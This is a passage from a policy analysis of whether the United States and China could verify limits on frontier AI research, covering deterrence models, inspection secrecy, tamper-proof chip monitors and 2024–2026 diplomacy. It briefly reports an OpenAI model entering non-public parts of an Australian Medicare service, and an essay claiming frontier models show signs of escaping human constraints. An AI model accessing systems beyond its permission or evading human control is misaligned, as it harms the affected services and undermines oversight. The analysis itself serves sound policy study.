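The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker that knows all three numbers. Real leaders might overestimate what superintelligence would bring them or underestimate the monitors, and a laboratory that defies its government has its own gains and losses. The chance of detection is probably not the same every month either. A project may be easiest to notice at the start, when it is hiring people and buying chips.

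### Why deterrence may weaken with time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier development between a leading country and one six months behind. In the main example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating without a response, and 1 if the other side finds out and both race. In the notation above, *g* is 0.7 and *L* is 1.5, so the chance of detection must be at least 32% to deter cheating.

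Monitors have to detect cheating before the follower overtakes the leader. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project that began two years into it would need less than six months. Monitoring would then have to be about twice as intensive to deter cheating equally well.

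In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost delays that point to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Closely matched rivals need more monitoring. A follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

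Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing because it requires only that a growing stock of chips makes secret research faster. It suggests that limits on new chips would help an agreement on research last longer.

Deterrence is also a lower standard than prevention. At Gan's 32% threshold, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

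The penalty for being caught depends on whether the other side would respond. Gan also tries a version of the model in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. In that version, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing, so its threat to race is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

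*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a state loses more by abandoning it. Fear of catastrophe gives each side a reason to comply, but it also makes each side less willing to punish cheating by restarting the race.

### Showing enough without showing too much

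Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this exposure the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more inspection than is safe to allow.

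In the model, if inspections exposed nothing else of military value, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could agree to more inspections. The main version lets only one state arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the results also hold when both can.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how weak those forces were. In Iraq, the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so inspecting it would have helped American efforts to overthrow him. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons, which it did not.

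The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make monitoring easier for rivals to accept. The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then decided it could not let Soviet inspectors do the same in America. It later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

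These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement. They do not show how often it is the real reason an agreement fails, because a government that wants to keep arming can also cite its need for secrecy.

The trade-off is especially severe for AI research, because an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code learns its methods, whereas one who counts missiles does not learn how to build them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects, one of them forbidden, and inspectors read a random sample. Reading 25 gives them a 25% chance of finding the forbidden project and exposes a quarter of the laboratory's work. To reach the 75% chance required for a strongly tempted state, they would have to read 75 projects. If a larger violation left traces in three projects, reading 25 would give them a 58% chance of finding at least one.

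Rivals might agree to open only their less sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. An AI agreement could likewise open commercial laboratories and leave out military ones, though a government that wanted to cheat could then run its project in a military laboratory. Commercial sites are also harder to open if companies run military work in the same data centres. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

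A neutral inspectorate could in theory see everything and report only violations. But the CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq, and both governments would remember that when choosing the inspectorate's staff.

### Technologies with many uses

States have limited some military technologies but not others, though almost all have civilian counterparts. Political scientists attribute part of this difference to two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

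| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, checked mainly by satellite |
| Warships in the 1920s | Yes | Yes | Limits, checked by spies and press reports |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the late 1970s | No | Yes | Three rounds of failed talks |

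The same enrichment plants can supply nuclear power or nuclear weapons, so inspectors have to go inside to check which. States could accept this because the inspections reveal little about their armed forces. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Inspecting such spacecraft would have exposed technology that both the armed forces and commercial operators relied on.

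AI research most resembles the anti-satellite case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. AI is also spreading through civilian industry and the armed forces, so anyone who inspects its code can learn a great deal about both.

This is a strong reason to expect limits on research to have little success, but it applies less to limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips without reading any code.

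A broader ban can also be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers between the world wars could have banned all mechanised vehicles, so inspectors would not have had to tell military ones from civilian ones. That ban would have done enormous damage to the civilian economy. A ban on all AI training would similarly make inspection easier but harm the civilian economy.

Governments could instead restrict what people do with AI and respond to harmful acts when they see them. This avoids most of the inspections, but the response comes after the harm, so it does little to address the fear that the first superintelligence could be an irreversible disaster.

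### Checks that keep secrets

In principle, software could review the code of all 100 of the laboratory's projects and report only violations, without revealing the rest of the work. Harack and colleagues propose running confidential checks in a data centre whose hardware and code both sides have verified. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would verify claims about how the chip was used.

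Both sides would have to trust this equipment. The host would fear that a device was leaking its secrets, and the inspecting side would fear that the host had altered the device to always report compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the devices would have to be fully open source, auditable and resistant to tampering even by states. It adds that early versions may have to compromise on security.

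Security features built into chips raise a further problem, because China would have good reason to suspect a hidden back door in an American chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes separate devices that both sides would vet and attach to existing chips, but predicts that, without substantial further research, states will be able to get around both these devices and the built-in features.

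Random checks would help. Suppose a host installs 100 devices and inspectors choose 10 to take apart. If the host has altered 20, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered device. If it has altered only one, their chance is 10%. The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration, which is difficult in a chip with billions of parts.

Even a monitoring device that works as intended can reveal secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so an inspector who could keep asking whether the code used a particular method could gradually work out what the laboratory was doing. The two sides would have to fix the questions in advance, which would require them to agree on exactly what was forbidden.

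### Agreeing on what is forbidden

Scher deliberately leaves open where the boundary of restricted research should lie. A rule that counts operations or chips is easy to apply but may not achieve its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about tests, since states could prove that a model scored below a limit without knowing whether the limit made anyone safer. A rule against work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence is closer to what its supporters want, but two governments could apply it honestly and disagree about what it forbids.

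Five American hospitals might want to train a model together to find tumours, but privacy rules would stop them from pooling their scans. Each hospital could instead train on its own eight H100s, and the five could regularly combine what their models had learned. Their engineers might then find a way to do this while sending only a hundredth as much data between sites. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow the medical application but restrict methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites.

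| Question | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What is the project for? | Finding tumours | Permitted |
| What does the new method do? | Makes it easier to train across separate sites | Restricted |
| How many chips does each site have? | 8, below the draft's threshold of 16 | No chip monitoring |
| How many do the sites have together? | 40 | Chip monitoring, if linked sites count as one cluster |
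| Would the method work for a frontier language model? | Unknown | Open to dispute |

American officials could reasonably call the project permitted, and Chinese officials could reasonably call it restricted. If the hospitals were in China, the two governments might well swap positions. An experiment could not easily settle the last question, because testing the method on a large language model would probably be restricted too.

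One compromise is to let the work continue under supervision, which the draft allows for what it calls controlled research. The hospitals could declare their chips, let inspectors read the code that combines their models, and get approval before publishing the method. They would lose little because they don't sell AI, while a company that had developed the same method for its own products would have much more to keep secret.

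The governments could find many of their disagreements before signing anything by separately classifying the same sample projects as permitted or forbidden. Suppose each forbids 10 projects out of 100, but only five are on both lists. They agree about 90 of the 100, yet each permits half of what the other forbids. Under an agreement, one government could consider any of the 10 disputed projects a violation, while the other considered the accusation false. As in the compliance model, the risk of unjustified punishment would make both less willing to comply.

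A joint panel could rule on disputed cases and build precedents. But the more precisely its rulings described forbidden methods, the more they would help a covert project looking for ideas. Keeping the rulings secret would avoid this, but then ordinary researchers could not tell whether they were breaking the rules.

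## What the two governments and their scientists have coordinated

The United States and China have no joint panel that could rule on such cases. They held their first formal talks on AI in 2024, and by early December 2026 they had agreed on a few principles, a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on AI research or given the other the right to check what its laboratories do.

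### The first talks

On 14 May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their industry, and the delegations published no joint statement. They held no second round of talks before Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

At the United Nations that year, China also co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Neither resolution is binding, and the two countries would have to do so little to follow them that there is nothing to verify.

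In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing, because neither had much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The promise also did not cover the software that interprets radar signals or recommends targets, so a president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would still count as being in control. To check even this narrow promise, each side would have to see how the other's nuclear command works, which both keep secret.

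The agreement with the most practical content, on science and technology, does not cover AI. The two countries signed it in 1979, let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it for five years that December. According to the US State Department, the new version covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, such as AI and quantum computing, which American officials gave as examples. Its terms on sharing data are stronger than before and partly checkable, since an agency can tell whether it has received the data it was promised. But the agreement governs cooperation between government agencies, so it neither authorises nor forbids most joint AI papers by university researchers.

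### The September 2026 summit

Under Donald Trump, AI became part of the trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry called this round the first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to National Business Daily. Putting economic officials in charge gives AI senior attention, but it also makes it easier for either side to trade AI safety against tariffs.

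Trump and Xi adopted the proposal in Washington later that week, and each government published its own list of results. According to the American list, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue. In both versions, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both include a channel for incidents.

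*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list does not use the term. The difference is harmless in a dialogue but could cause trouble in a treaty. The administration uses the term for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than people, so a promise to restrict "super intelligence" could refer to either a hypothetical future system or an ordinary chatbot.

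*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports no major breakthroughs, though the two militaries planned a memorandum on crisis communication.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service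 had been Chinese, American officials might have thought the episode too minor to report, while Chinese officials who discovered it themselves might have suspected espionage.

Each government can check that the channel works by sending test messages, as the operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline do every hour, but these tests cannot show whether anyone will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Each government would also find it hard to know if the other had failed to report an incident, unless the effects reached its own territory.

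### What happened in November

In their September lists, both governments promised another exchange, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

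Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's Chinese-language readout and the accounts Trump and Bessent gave the next day have little in common on AI.

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Trump said he and Xi had agreed to develop them together | Xi called for communication and coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control |
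| Military AI | Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions | No mention |
| Wider cooperation | Bessent stressed that the two countries would still compete | Trump proposed more cooperation on "superintelligence", along with energy and farm products |
| The promised dialogue | Bessent had said the meeting would advance it | No mention |

Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quoted Trump making this claim at a White House press conference. He did not say in the quoted remarks what the rules would be. A day earlier, in Shenzhen, he had opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal with China alone, but neither government has published such a deal.

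The military principle goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons, but Bessent described its scope in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies it to "any military decisions" and then only to launching a "major military operation". Under the second wording, a general could order an attack and let drones choose every target. The Chinese readout confirms neither wording. Compliance would also be hard for an outsider to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look the same as one that does not.

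The November dialogue probably did not take place as a separate meeting. The governments had announced no date for it two days before the summit, and by early December there appeared to be no public record of it. Officials may have met privately, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The publicly known result is a spoken principle that only one side has described. The Chinese readout mentions a plan of action for stable relations, which might later cover AI. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

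### What scientists have agreed

Scientists have proposed more specific limits on AI than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, brought together senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed five "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers.

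In Venice that September, they called for an international research programme on verification. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines whose observance other countries could verify.

These statements come closer to restricting research than any official text does, because a ban on unapproved self-improvement would limit how laboratories use AI to build AI. But the signatories spoke only for themselves, so the statements do not bind any laboratory, and nobody promised to inspect one.

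The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, sets priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries helped to draw it up, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from several leading AI companies. The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals gain from sharing because the results give nobody much of a competitive advantage. Aircraft makers share lessons from crashes for the same reason. The document does not commit anyone to fund these priorities or stop anyone from working on something else.

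One commitment by companies has been easier to check, because anyone could see who had kept it. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR's 2025 survey of such policies covered 12 companies, and Zhipu was not among them. Publication shows only that a company has a policy. To check whether the company follows it, an outsider would need the kind of access that METR later had at Anthropic.

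The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Their experts compiled a glossary of terms in English and Chinese. Two governments that cannot agree on a name for the technology would need such a glossary before they could define restricted research. Participants also discussed human control of nuclear weapons well before the leaders endorsed it in Lima, but the idea was common among arms control experts, so it is unclear how much credit the dialogue deserves for that endorsement.

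### The nuclear laboratories

In the 1990s American and Chinese scientists worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material and to verify a ban on nuclear tests, which are even more sensitive subjects. The US nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began these unclassified exchanges in 1994 with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a protection system in Beijing that combined equipment from both countries.

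Securing nuclear material was a good subject for rivals to discuss because each country was safer if the other kept track of its plutonium, and scientists could talk about locks, sensors and bookkeeping without revealing how a warhead worked.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The laboratory exchange ended that year. The Cox Report was probably not the only cause, because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks before its release.

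Scholars at Stanford University later criticised the report for factual errors and weak evidence. Prosecutors never proved that Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the affair, had spied for China. But US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably helped its programme. They listed contact with foreign scientists among China's other sources and said they could not determine how much each source had contributed. The laboratories therefore could not prove that their exchange had been harmless.

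Contact outside government lasted longer. Arms control committees of American and Chinese scientists, which first met in 1988, continued through the crisis and published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in 2008. The governments resumed work on civilian nuclear security in the 2000s, and a training centre opened in Beijing with American support in 2016. But the weapons laboratories did not regain the close working relationship they had in the 1990s.

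An official AI exchange would be at least as vulnerable, because AI safety and AI capability often depend on the same code, whereas nuclear scientists could discuss locks without revealing warhead designs. A single credible accusation of theft could end the exchange, even if the stolen material had come from elsewhere.

### Evidence that they could cooperate

Concern about losing control of AI now has official support in China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and a runaway increase in AI capability could endanger humanity's survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

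The essay is good evidence that the danger has become a respectable subject within the party. It could be diplomacy, since the country that is behind in a race has the most to gain from slowing it, but the journal's main readers are party officials, and the leadership would have little reason to alarm them just to influence Washington. The essay is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits, because it commits the government to nothing and Chinese companies continue to build frontier models.

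Some cooperation also doesn't require sharing secrets. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed whether sharing different kinds of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They found that verification methods and shared protocols were the most suitable for cooperation. EconoTimes reports that the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan similarly suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

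To start the incident channel, officials from the two governments could consider 20 invented incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign bank or a stolen model appearing online, and separately decide which they would report. They could then compare answers to find where their reporting thresholds differ before a real incident occurs.

### Evidence against

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

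*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials, in talks in July, defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had closed much of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. Nobody outside the companies can easily determine how much distillation contributed, because that depends on what went into each model's training.

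The dispute shows how the two governments would argue about a breach of a real agreement. The American companies hold the records of who used their models and have commercial reasons to exaggerate the problem. The Chinese companies hold the training data and have reasons to conceal it. The two governments do not agree that the conduct is wrong, and neither accepts the other as a neutral judge.

Distillation also complicates the most promising kind of exchange. To test an American model for dangerous abilities, Chinese experts have to ask it questions, and they could train a rival model on the answers. A cap on the number of answers would reduce this risk. In a hypothetical case where a safety test needed 5,000 answers and useful distillation needed a million, a limit of 10,000 would allow the test but provide only 1% of the answers needed for distillation. A small set of well-chosen answers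 might still be valuable for training, however.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. The US signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries as well. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said countries should not form exclusive circles around AI, China News Service reported. Shortly before that, the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

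These measures give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American proposals for monitoring chips are meant to hold China back, but they do not rule out coordination. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while restricting trade in advanced technology, and Bessent met He only 12 days after the distillation accusation.

Trump's view is probably a larger obstacle to mutual limits. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. A president who believes his country is winning has little reason to accept a limit, and if he accepted one, he would have to expect his rival to cheat.

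On balance, the evidence supports the exchange of information and perhaps some parallel rules. The two governments have kept talking through serious disputes, but none of their agreements would stop their laboratories from doing anything they did before.

### Whether separate research communities make agreement harder

Joint research and political agreement have not consistently gone together. American and Soviet scientists wrote few papers together during the Cold War, yet their governments negotiated detailed limits on nuclear weapons. The United States and China had more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries for more than a decade before their governments began formal talks on AI in 2024. By then, the two research communities had been drifting apart, relative to what chance would predict, for over 20 years.

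Much of the recent political separation seems to result from rivalry. Governments tightened visa, grant and travel rules because they already distrusted each other. The NeurIPS dispute also came from this rivalry, since it began with US sanctions on Chinese organisations.

Separation may still slowly reduce personal contacts between the two countries' scientists, and the loss would go unnoticed until negotiators needed those contacts. Several of the Chinese scientists who lead the unofficial dialogues built their careers partly in the United States. Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua, and Zhang spent many years at Microsoft. They know their American counterparts personally and can tell a serious technical objection from a political one. If fewer young researchers now move between the countries, the next generation of negotiators will have fewer such contacts.

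Governments need few specialists to agree on broad principles. Trump and Xi could endorse human control of weapons without consulting an engineer. But to verify an agreement, specialists from both countries have to examine the same devices, argue about their weaknesses and persuade their own governments that the result is sound. The separation between the two countries' research communities therefore probably makes the technical parts of an agreement harder to design, without doing much to prevent the two governments from wanting one.

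### Third countries and joint research on verification

Third countries have helped rivals with this kind of work before. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists, including experts from both Cold War blocs, began studying how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing earthquake recordings. The group later ran worldwide trials and solved many technical problems before politicians were ready to use the solutions. The monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is partly based on its work.

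Singapore is an obvious host for something similar in AI, and countries with close research ties to both sides could supply staff. The host would need advanced chips for the experiments, and the new American restrictions on foreign data centres could make it hard to let Chinese engineers use those chips. Countries that join US supply chain agreements may also look less neutral to Beijing.

Rivals can also test a verification method at each other's sites. In the 1980s the United States would not ratify a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, partly because it and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment gave both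 sides shared measurements to work from instead of an argument about methods, but it doesn't fully explain the agreement, because improving relations had made the experiment possible.

An AI version could use openly released models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. An American team might run ordinary requests on 1,000 chips and secretly use 64 of them for training, while a Chinese team tried to find the hidden training with a monitoring device that both teams had inspected. The teams would then swap roles. Neither would have to show the other a frontier model or its training code. After enough trials, both governments would know how often the device missed a violation and how often it raised a false alarm. Nobody has yet measured these error rates for restricted AI research.

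Funding for such a project might have to come from foundations or a third country, because the science agreement excludes AI and the proposed US grants regulation could bar American universities from using federal money for it. Chinese participants might also need permission to travel. The teams would learn least about the hardest case, which is finding an undeclared laboratory, because the exercise would use chips that both sides know about.
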